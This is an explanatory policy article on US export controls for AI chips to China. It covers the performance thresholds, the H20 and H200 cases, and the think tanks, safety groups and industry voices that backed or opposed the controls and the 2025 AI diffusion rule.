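# How security conservatives, market-oriented groups and AI safety groups backed US AI chip export controls, and where they split

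## How US export controls on AI chips work

An export control bars companies from sending a product abroad, or to certain countries or users, without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips, the processors that companies use to build and run AI models, and of the machines that make those chips. The controls have drawn support from conservatives who see China as the main threat to the United States and from organisations whose main worry is severe harm from advanced AI, two groups that agree on little else. Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the chips, has lobbied for looser rules, arguing that Chinese buyers will otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. Analysts who start from free-trade principles want the controls kept narrow or removed. Much of the dispute since 2025 has been about details, such as how to calculate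 a number in a regulation or what an official should assume before reviewing a licence application.

### Licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps a list of sensitive products and, for each product, decides which destinations require a licence. It can also require a licence because of who the buyer is or how the buyer plans to use the goods, such as to build a supercomputer. A chip that falls below every threshold on the list can therefore still need a licence.

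TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain American software or technology. It extended that claim to advanced chips in October 2022.

A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, which decides together with other government departments. Most of the political debate is about whether officials should refuse by default. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives an unusually good reason to approve the sale. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and judge each sale on its facts. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to China in 2022, then moved the H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review in January 2026.

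Companies act on this distinction. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal.

A licence also does not guarantee a sale. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted the imports, and in November 2026 Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping such chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

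### Putting a number on a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS had to say how powerful a chip is. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The basic step in AI computing is the multiply-accumulate: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Take the number of these steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could do at its theoretical best (BIS calls this figure MacTOPS). Double it, because chip makers by custom count the multiplication and the addition separately. Then multiply by the length in bits of the numbers that the chip is handling:

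TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

If a chip has several processing units, their totals are added together. The formula includes bit length because a chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so counting operations alone would give the chip a higher score for less precise arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the example of a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying trillions of operations by bit length gives 4,800 in both cases. If the results differ by bit length, the highest one counts.

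Nvidia rates the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure already includes the doubling in the TPP formula, so the H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion for the H200, but that assumes the chip skips over zeros, a shortcut BIS doesn't count. Without it, the figure is half as large, and the H200's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. That is 6.7 times the H20's TPP, consistent with the "over six times" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

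### The 2022 thresholds and the chips that slipped under them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) rested on the claim that China was using advanced computing for military planning, mass surveillance and the design of weapons, including nuclear weapons. BIS controlled a chip if its processing performance reached 4,800, calculated in much the same way as above, and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was reasonable on its face, because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so a chip with a slow link is less useful in a big cluster.

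A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so a designer could stay legal by missing one. Nvidia slowed the link on its leading chip of the time, the H100, to 400 gigabytes a second, left its computing power mostly unchanged, and sold the result in China as the H800. Chinese firms could buy it for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science and technology policy. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose models startled Washington early in 2025, trained them largely on H800s and H20s.

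In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless of how fast it exchanged data with other chips. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. This covers small chips that have a modest TPP individually but that a buyer could combine. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 came under the full control if its performance density reached 5.92.

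Below that, BIS set a lower tier for data-centre chips: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship these chips to China under an exception if they notified BIS first. The same update applied the presumption of denial to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid it by taking delivery at a foreign subsidiary.

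Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. Nvidia almost certainly designed the chip to stay under both limits.

### Why a slow chip can be good at inference

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP and is a poor substitute for it in training models. But it can be better than the H100 for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, because it has higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 thresholds covered memory bandwidth.

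A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and in the simplest case the chip has to read the whole model from memory for every token. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so with a 70-gigabyte model it can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, which raises the limit to about 57. The H100's spare arithmetic capacity doesn't help here, because the processor is idle while it waits for data. The H20's limit is 1.19 times the H100's, close to the 20% advantage at inference that the Institute for Progress gave for the H20.

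The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because one pass through memory serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. *Ban the H20*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called the H20 superior for "particular inference workloads", with a quicker response when it handles few requests at a time. The advantage shrinks further in training, where the chip processes a great deal of text each time it reads the model from memory, so computing power usually matters most.

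The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that inference matters for export controls because it is no longer just the last, commercial step after a model is built. Labs now use it to write synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Reasoning models also use far more computing on each answer than earlier models did. The institute therefore wanted BIS to make memory bandwidth a third control measure alongside TPP and density.

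In January 2026, BIS brought memory into the rules for how officials treat applications to export chips to China. The 2023 thresholds still determine whether a chip needs a licence. An application can get case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, counting all traffic between the processor and its memory chips, and if the exporter meets a list of conditions. A chip that reaches either limit faces the presumption of denial.

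| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Under the 2023 thresholds, but needs a licence since April 2025 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Needs a licence; case-by-case review possible since January 2026 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Needs a licence; case-by-case review possible since January 2026 |
| B30A (proposed) | about 30,000 | about 4,000 | Presumption of denial; President Trump declined to allow it |
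| B300 (Blackwell) | about 60,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H100 and H200 have identical scores because they contain the same processor. The H200 differs in its memory, which is newer and comes in six stacks rather than five, according to a comparison by the Institute for Progress. The next generation was Blackwell, with the B300 as its flagship. The B30A was a planned cut-down Blackwell chip for China with about half the B300's power. It never went on sale, so its figures are the reported ones. It would have been well under the January 2026 limit on memory but over the limit on processing.

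The controls set several thresholds, so comparisons depend on which one is used. The Institute for Progress put the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the limit, which is correct for the 1,600 threshold. The two chips are at 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

### Ways round the controls

A Chinese company that cannot get a licence can obtain computing power in three other ways. Smugglers buy chips in a country where the sale is legal and send them on to China. A company can also rent chips in another country's data centre and use them over the internet. BIS began to require licences for large remote-access arrangements only on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Finally, China can buy chipmaking equipment and produce its own chips, although the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party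 judged that China's weakness in such equipment still leaves it with weaker chips and a dependence on foreign cloud computing.

### From committee to the defence bill

BIS set every threshold above itself. Congress gave the agency its powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS change its rules without first publishing a proposal and waiting for comments. One administration can therefore quickly loosen controls that another tightened, and the same administration can tighten and loosen them within a few months. People who dislike a decision or fear the next one ask Congress to write their preferred rule into law.

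Most ordinary bills stall in Congress. After a sponsor introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that handles the subject, which for export controls is Foreign Affairs in the House of Representatives and Banking in the Senate. The committee may amend the bill in a session called a markup, then vote to send it to the full chamber. Floor time is scarce, and in the Senate a bill that meets determined opposition needs 60 of the 100 votes to advance.

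Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US military policy, every year for more than six decades, so sponsors of other bills try to attach their measures to it. Each chamber's Armed Services Committee writes its own version, and a sponsor can get a measure into that draft or have a committee member propose it as an amendment. A sponsor who misses that chance can offer it when the full chamber debates the bill, if the leadership allows a vote (in the House, the Rules Committee decides which amendments get one).

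Negotiators from the two chambers then merge their versions, mostly in private, and drop many riders. They can remove a provision that one chamber has passed or add one that neither has. By custom they listen to the chairs of the committees responsible for the subject, so a Banking chairman can block an export control that Armed Services members support. Both chambers then vote yes or no on the finished text. Few members will vote against the defence bill over one provision, and a president who dislikes a rider has to accept it or veto the whole bill.

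The defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2019, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018, barred federal agencies from buying equipment that uses components from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. It also contained the Export Control Reform Act.

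## Who backed the controls and why

The 2018 law that gave BIS its powers also required it to identify "foundational" technologies that China should not have and restrict their export. In 2022 BIS acknowledged that it had not identified any. Conservative China specialists were still complaining about this a year later. They welcomed the October 2022 rule on AI chips but immediately asked who would make BIS enforce it.

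Others backed the same rule for reasons that had little to do with the Chinese army. Those reasons hardly mattered while the question was whether Nvidia could sell its best chips in China, but they matter a good deal for other questions, such as whether to subsidise American factories or whether the government should track chips inside the United States.

### The security case

The fullest account is in *Winning the New Cold War* (2023), a broad plan for confronting China from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank. Its proposals on export controls are in *Part II. The Plan to Counter China* (2023). Heritage started from the rule that America should not sell China technology that strengthens its army, threatens US allies or helps the Communist Party abuse human rights. It accused the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of having long put export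 revenue ahead of security, and judged from the little data available that BIS approved almost every deal with suspect Chinese buyers. It wanted BIS to justify its licences to Congress in writing, and it wanted at least one security agency to have a veto. It also suggested that Congress might take export controls away from the Commerce Department after a review.

Heritage admitted that some firms would lose deals and revenue, but judged that "it is worth the cost". It was thinking of the Soviet Union, which could not keep pace technologically without Western products. It thought the controls could stay narrow because only a few countries make the most advanced goods. Those countries would have to join in, though, and Heritage was prepared to penalise companies in friendly countries that sold restricted technology to China.

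Two Heritage researchers combined a hawkish position on China with free-market economics. In *Chinese Exports Controls Overdue*, Chiang and Walsh (2023) welcomed the chip rule as a way to curb China's progress "at least temporarily" but rejected matching Chinese subsidies. They compared the $52.7 billion in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, with the $1.4 trillion that China planned to invest in its technology firms by 2025, and concluded that the United States couldn't win a subsidy contest and shouldn't enter one. The Heritage plan would instead bring factories home with lower taxes and fewer regulations.

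Heritage's support also depends a good deal on how far behind China's chipmakers are. In *Don't Feed the Beast*, Smith (2025) called selling H200 chips to China "a colossal mistake", but added that Washington would have to rethink the controls if China learned to make competitive chips at comparable scale and reliability.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favours economic pressure on US adversaries, argued that Chinese firms need more chips, more electricity and bigger data centres to match the performance of American ones, which makes it hard for them to compete on cost (FDD, 2025). It also noted that Beijing was already trying to make its own chips before the controls existed. This counters the claim that the controls caused the Chinese effort, but leaves open whether they sped it up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that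 China would win the AI race, and soon afterwards revised this to China being "nanoseconds behind". In response, an FDD witness told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Chinese leaders and AI developers were far less confident about China's prospects than Huang, and that the American lead in computing was large and growing (FDD, 2026).

A separate argument was that the United States could not reliably sell to harmless Chinese companies while refusing dangerous ones. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, made a version of it in testimony to Congress on American investment in China. Pottinger (2024) described China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state turns civilian technology to military use. He cited a 2017 law that obliges all Chinese organisations to help the intelligence services in secret, and he noted that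 party cells now sit inside nominally private firms. He wanted rules for whole sectors because officials can't keep up with Chinese firms one at a time. The Treasury's blacklist of military-linked companies had reached only 68 names. The same reasoning applies to chips. If no Chinese buyer is reliably civilian, checking buyers is mostly wasted effort and the rule has to apply to the product, as a threshold on processing performance does.

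Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank with a long free-market tradition, told a U.S. House hearing in 2023 that South Korea's exemption from the chip controls undermined their purpose. He objected most to American investment in China. American investment in Chinese stocks and bonds had risen by $780 billion from 2017 to 2020, during a supposed trade war, and he thought it absurd to keep a technology from Chinese buyers while Americans funded its development in China. He also wanted Congress to legislate, because executive orders don't last.

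*AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, by Turkel at the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, starts from the alarm in Washington over DeepSeek.

### Economic nationalists

American Compass, a think tank that wants conservatives to put domestic industry ahead of free trade, supports chip controls as strongly as Heritage does, but for a different reason. Its 2023 paper *Protecting the American Market from Subversion by the CCP* called for a "hard break" with China and said the problem was not primarily one of national security. American Compass was concerned about what happens when a free market trades with one that a state controls. Businesses go where the profit is, and Beijing can make it profitable to move factories to China or keep quiet about China's conduct. On this view, the economic relationship would be corrosive even if China disarmed.

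American Compass credited the Biden administration with the 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment, which it thought had badly handicapped the Chinese industry. But it disliked the thinking behind them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described a "small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a few military technologies and normal trade in everything else. American Compass wanted strict protection to cover far more. It conceded that nearly everything it proposed would fail an economist's cost-benefit test, and it saw burdensome rules on investment in China as a benefit because it wanted to discourage that investment.

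American Compass' later paper on chips, *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, recommended a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, partly on the grounds that Chinese chips were at least a generation behind. But American Compass seems unlikely to do what Smith suggested and relax the rules if the gap closed. It would still object to the trade itself, and it favours the industrial policy that Heritage distrusts.

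### Groups that want faster innovation and tighter controls

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank with roots in Silicon Valley, treated the controls as an administrative problem. In *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition*, the foundation's economist Hammond (2024) asked Congress to give BIS the $223.4 million it had requested, an increase of about $43 million. He reported that the agency had recently gone from one Mandarin speaker to two, and that its agents tracked smugglers with what amounted to Google searches and giant spreadsheets.

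Hammond also explained that the work would grow even if BIS changed nothing. The thresholds are fixed and chips keep improving, so a larger share of new chips crosses the line every year. Forecasters expected production of Nvidia's H100 alone to triple in 2024. As volumes grew, a small gap in enforcement would become a large one. He wanted the Commerce Department to study Chinese use of American chips through cloud services, and also "on-chip mechanisms", which are features built into a chip that help officials see or limit how a buyer uses it.

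The Institute for Progress, the think tank that wanted memory bandwidth added to the thresholds, also backed the controls. It wants the United States to build more AI capacity, faster, and it sees the controls as one part of keeping a lead.

### Safety groups

The safety groups' documents on chips hardly mention AI safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in April 2025 to ask for restrictions on the H20. Carson argued that sales of the chip would help China surpass the United States in AI, and cited the Institute for Progress on why inference matters. He also suggested that the restriction would give the Trump administration leverage in its trade dispute, much as China was using its rare earths. A security conservative might have objected to that last argument, because a control used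 as leverage can be traded away.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* reads much the same. It quotes Senator Tom Cotton and compares selling chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters. It says the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%, and that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year when Chinese demand for the H20 alone was about 1.8 million. It also presents the American lead as a way to spread AI through the economy faster, an argument an industry lobbyist could make. It does not discuss AI systems that escape human control, the danger its sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, is best known for warning about. This is probably because both documents aim to persuade a Republican administration, and the Action Fund relies heavily on that administration's own statements.

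The safety argument for chip controls is in the research literature, where Sastry, Heim and colleagues set it out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers of powerful models need data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to see, but they also need chips, which are physical objects and hard to hide in very large clusters. Officials can count chips, a few companies make nearly all of them, and a government can withhold them. Anyone who wants to find out who is training a dangerous model, or to stop them, would therefore start with the chips. Governments can use this power through export controls or through rules on domestic data centres.

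Safety researchers who favour the controls also argue that a longer lead over China would give American labs time for safety work. If the leading American labs were only a few months ahead, they couldn't slow down without a Chinese lab overtaking them, but with a two-year lead they could. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He suggested that democracies could use part of a lead to make models safe.

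Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been the most consistent supporter of chip controls among the big AI companies. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that democracies build AI quickly while denying or delaying their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he argued that well-enforced controls might determine whether China could match the United States. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it also benefits commercially if they are short of chips.

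Others in the field think this strategy is part of the danger. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei in October 2024 with an essay that called the plan for democracies to lead in AI a delusion. He argued that nobody yet knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, so no country can win a race to build it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that even talk of a race could make cooperation between countries harder and push developers to cut corners.

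One worry about the chip controls is that Beijing will see them as an attempt to hold China down, invest heavily in its own industry and lose interest in any agreement on AI risk. American companies, meanwhile, could treat their lead as a reason to build faster. Safety researchers therefore disagree largely about whether companies with a comfortable lead would use any of it to be more cautious. Only domestic rules, not export controls, could make them do so.

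Several of these groups have received money from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finance. It disclosed general-support grants to the Center for AI Safety of about $5 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2023. It has also funded the Institute for Progress, whose enthusiasm for building quickly differs from the Center's outlook, so a shared funder is weak evidence of shared views. The funding is still relevant because critics of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip licences, later attacked the coalition's motives.

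### The case against

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, made the business argument in *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023). An advanced chip costs a great deal to design and relatively little to make. If the design costs $1 billion and each chip costs $10,000 to make, a company that sells 300,000 chips needs $13,333 for each one to break even. If export controls cut its sales by a third, it needs $15,000 and has less money left to design the next chip.

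ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) predicted a "death spiral" of falling revenue, less research and worse products. It noted that China buys around a third of all semiconductors, and that Washington was subsidising chip companies through the CHIPS Act while cutting their sales. But the one-third figure covers every kind of chip, and the controls don't affect most of them. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) used an economic model to estimate the losses, but it too covered more than the AI chip rules, since it modelled a much larger break with China.

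ITIF's spiral argument also assumes that American chipmakers are short of customers, but demand for AI chips has rarely been weak. When chips are scarce, a processor that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer and the revenue isn't lost. The Action Fund takes this position, and in August 2026 a conservative coalition letter on the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026) page likewise argued that legal sales to China were worsening shortages for American and allied buyers.

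ITIF does not want to abolish the controls. In *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), it said they should delay China's progress and keep it dependent on American chips for as long as possible, and it complained that successive administrations kept changing the rules with little backing from Congress. David Feith, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had used nearly the same language about dependence at the 2023 hearing where Scissors spoke, but he was praising the controls because he thought they would stop China from making its own advanced chips. People who want China to depend on American technology can still disagree about whether to sell it the chips, mostly because they disagree about whether China would build its own industry regardless.

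CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) argued that by cutting China off immediately, the United States gave up long-term influence over Chinese AI and hurried China towards independence. James Erwin, policy director of the free-market lobby group Americans for Tax Reform, went further, claiming that the controls had accelerated Huawei's recovery and that China had responded with more than $150 billion in subsidies. The Action Fund's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips a year suggests that this recovery was still far from complete.

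The value of a delay also depends on how quickly AI advances. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* asks whether transformative AI will arrive within two or three years or take a decade or more. A temporary delay is worth a lot if the decisive period is short, but over a decade China may have time to make the chips it cannot buy. Amodei expects powerful AI soon, which partly explains why he sees value in a delay that looks wasteful to a trade economist.

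Clark Packard, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has criticized US trade policy more generally. In The China Project's interview *To compete with China, the U.S. should admit more immigrants*, he defended an essay that called Washington's approach "reflexively hawkish economically". In Senate testimony, Packard (2024) argued that the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States abandoned, would have created an American-led bloc to offset China's pull. As an alternative to export controls, the agreement would have made allies richer and closer to the United States, but it would not have restricted what China can buy. The economic commentator Stephen Moore has applied the free-market objection directly to chips. *Government control of chip sales has a shocking downside* (Moore, 2026) blamed politicians and bureaucrats for thinking they could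 manage the semiconductor trade better than the market.

### The same chips at home

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is a practical test of how much the supporters agreed. It required companies to tell the government about any data-centre cluster that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for training AI. An H100 chip does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so by that count the requirement began at roughly 100,000 H100s in one place. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

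The security case gives no reason to report or limit large chip clusters in the United States. If the purpose is to stay ahead of China, 100,000 chips in Texas are an advantage, and the government should help with permits and electricity. Heritage proposes much of that, with faster tax write-offs for research and equipment, lighter regulation and more energy production. American Compass would add industrial policy to get more built. People who accept the safety argument have a reason to want large clusters reported, and perhaps limited, in Texas as well as Shenzhen, because a model that its makers can't control is dangerous wherever they trained it.

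Security conservatives and AI safety researchers can both want chips that report their location, but for different purposes. Security conservatives want them to help catch smugglers. Safety researchers may also see them as a first step towards checking that countries are keeping an agreement on AI. The Action Fund stresses that officials who can track chips can safely approve more exports. An ally who supports location checks to catch smugglers might well oppose them if they applied to American data centres.

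### Who is speaking

Many of the documents in this dispute are letters signed by individuals, whose employers may have no position or may publish the opposite one. A CNAS commentary called the chip controls a mistake in January 2023, and Feith, a CNAS adjunct fellow, praised them to Congress a few months later. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a frequent witness on chips, opened his testimony in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* by saying that his employer takes no institutional positions and that the views were his own. Twenty experts and former officials signed the July 2025 letter against H20 sales, which MacKenzie announced for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*.

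The August 2026 letter carries three names, with job titles at American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm. Hammond introduced it on his think tank's website with "Today, I signed a coalition letter". Heritage Action's support is documented by more than a signature, because its campaign page *Stop Giving China Our Chips!* asks supporters to lobby Congress for three named chip bills. The page says the chips in question are the ones in our phones, which the controls on data-centre processors do not cover.

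## The AI diffusion rule and its rescission

At the end of 2024, a Chinese company could not legally buy an Nvidia H100 chip, but a Malaysian company could order thousands without US approval, and US officials suspected that some of those chips ended up in China. In its last full week in office, the Biden administration responded with a rule on AI chip sales to nearly every country. BIS published it on 15 January 2025 as the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, "diffusion" meaning the spread of AI technology abroad, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

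People who agreed about China disagreed about this rule, because it also limited what India, Poland and Switzerland could buy.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, with exemptions and limits based on the locations of the buyer and its parent company's headquarters.

The most favoured group was the United States and 18 allies: ten members of the European Union, along with Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could buy as many chips as they liked for use there, after certifying that they would not pass them on. China, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under a presumption of denial. All remaining countries fell into a middle group, and the rule's novelty was in how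 it treated them.

BIS would normally approve licences for a middle-group country until the chips it had licensed there since the start of 2025 reached 790 million in total processing performance (TPP). It would then refuse further licences until at least the end of 2027. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to double that amount. Small orders did not count towards the cap, because each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

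The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put these limits at about 1,700 chips for a small buyer and 50,000 for a country. These figures are the limits divided by the H100's TPP of 15,832, so a buyer of newer chips would have reached the limits with far fewer.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B300s (about 60,000 TPP each) |
|---|---|---|---|
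| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| The same country after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,300 |
| One approved national operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,400 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,400 |

Data-centre operators approved by BIS could exceed the national caps. BIS offered "universal" approval to companies from the favoured group, which in practice mostly meant the big American cloud providers. Companies with this approval could build in the middle group without a licence for each shipment, but they could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the favoured countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least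 half of their computing power in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in India, more than everyone else in India could have bought under the national cap.

Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" approval separately for each country. Their limit would have risen each quarter, from about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

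### What a Malaysian company would have faced

Under the diffusion rule, a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese owners would have needed no licence to order 1,500 H100s in 2025, because the order comes to 23.7 million TPP. The company would have signed a statement about how it would use the chips, and the seller would have had to tell BIS about any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

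An order for 10,000 chips comes to 158 million TPP. The seller would have applied for a licence with the purchase order attached and could have expected approval, but the order would have used just over a fifth of Malaysia's three-year allocation. Five such orders come to 791.6 million TPP, which exceeds the allocation, so the fifth company would have received about 100 fewer chips than it ordered.

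If the company had wanted 60,000 chips, more than the whole national cap, it would have needed national approval, which also depended on an arrangement between its government and Washington. With approval it could have had all 60,000 by the third quarter of 2025, but it would have had to meet the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud systems, build its server rooms without windows, and either keep guards on patrol around the clock or install an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. It would also have had to report its chips and customers to BIS twice a year and show that the chips hadn't left Malaysia, for instance by timing how long a signal took to reach a nearby secure server. Finally, it would have had to stop relying on advanced Chinese AI chips and network equipment, which would have ruled out Huawei.

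### Licences for model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. BIS proposed requiring a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose weights are not published. The requirement applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about what the largest models of the time needed. BIS did not restrict published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the best published model, because restricting a model does little good when a stronger one is free to download.

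BIS would presume denial for companies headquartered outside the favoured group. Approved operators would also need permission to train such a model in a middle-group country. If they adapted an existing one there, they could use no more than 25% of the computing that went into the original.

The training ban mattered because the chip caps alone would not have prevented the training it prohibited. At 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. It would take 1,700 chips nearly five years, which helps explain why BIS was not very concerned about small orders.

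The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the controls partly by the danger that capable models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons. Safety groups stress the same danger, which isn't specific to China.

### Defenders, opponents and people who wanted a better rule

Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation defended the rule after the administration had dropped it. In a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, Carson called it "an important step forward" and praised it for keeping chips and model weights from adversaries and their trading partners. He asked the new administration to stop the leaks in its own way, which suggests that he cared more about the rule's aim than its text.

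Anthropic defended the rule in more detail at the end of April 2025. It wanted to keep the tiers but lower the 1,700-chip exemption, make it easier for middle-group countries with secure data centres to get more chips, and give BIS more money for enforcement. It also said that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales".

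On the day the White House announced the rule, Nvidia had attacked it as a regulatory morass of more than 200 pages, drafted in secret, that would do nothing for American security. Before the announcement, Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, had predicted that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the final text, which left the favoured countries nearly unrestricted and allowed most small orders everywhere else. ITIF argued that countries forced to choose between the United States and China might prefer the one that was not threatening to cut them off. The Cato Institute and TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, also opposed the rule.

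Microsoft objected to the rule even though the company stood to gain from universal approval while its local competitors faced caps. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that customers in middle-group countries would lose confidence that they could get the computing power they would need later, and that China would benefit. He wanted the administration to drop the numerical caps and keep the security standards.

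FDD's view of the rule's design was quite close to Microsoft's. FDD judged in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) that the rule was rigid and would have held back AI industries in allied countries, but would also have made significant progress in keeping leading technology from China. The group wanted a replacement that let customers buy freely if they screened foreign investment, matched US export controls and protected their research.

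Heritage took a similar position a month after the repeal. In *Trump Must Protect American AI From China*, Smith and Burack (2025) accepted that the Biden version had needed "substantial reworking" but said a "superior AI diffusion rule" was urgently needed, covering model weights as well as chips. They complained that Western companies had built a business out of renting restricted chips to Chinese firms through the cloud, and that Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import the chips.

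Security conservatives and safety groups all wanted limits on what third countries could do with American chips. They differed over whether those limits should include a fixed number of chips for each country, but that disagreement did not divide one camp from the other. There were slight signs of a deeper disagreement. FDD saw it as a drawback that the rule would slow AI development in friendly countries, whereas someone who worries about powerful AI in general might see some benefit in having fewer very large clusters anywhere. But neither Carson nor Anthropic argued for the rule on that ground.

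### Would buyers have gone to Huawei?

Defenders of the caps expected that without them, chips would leak to China through third countries. Opponents expected the caps to drive those countries to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

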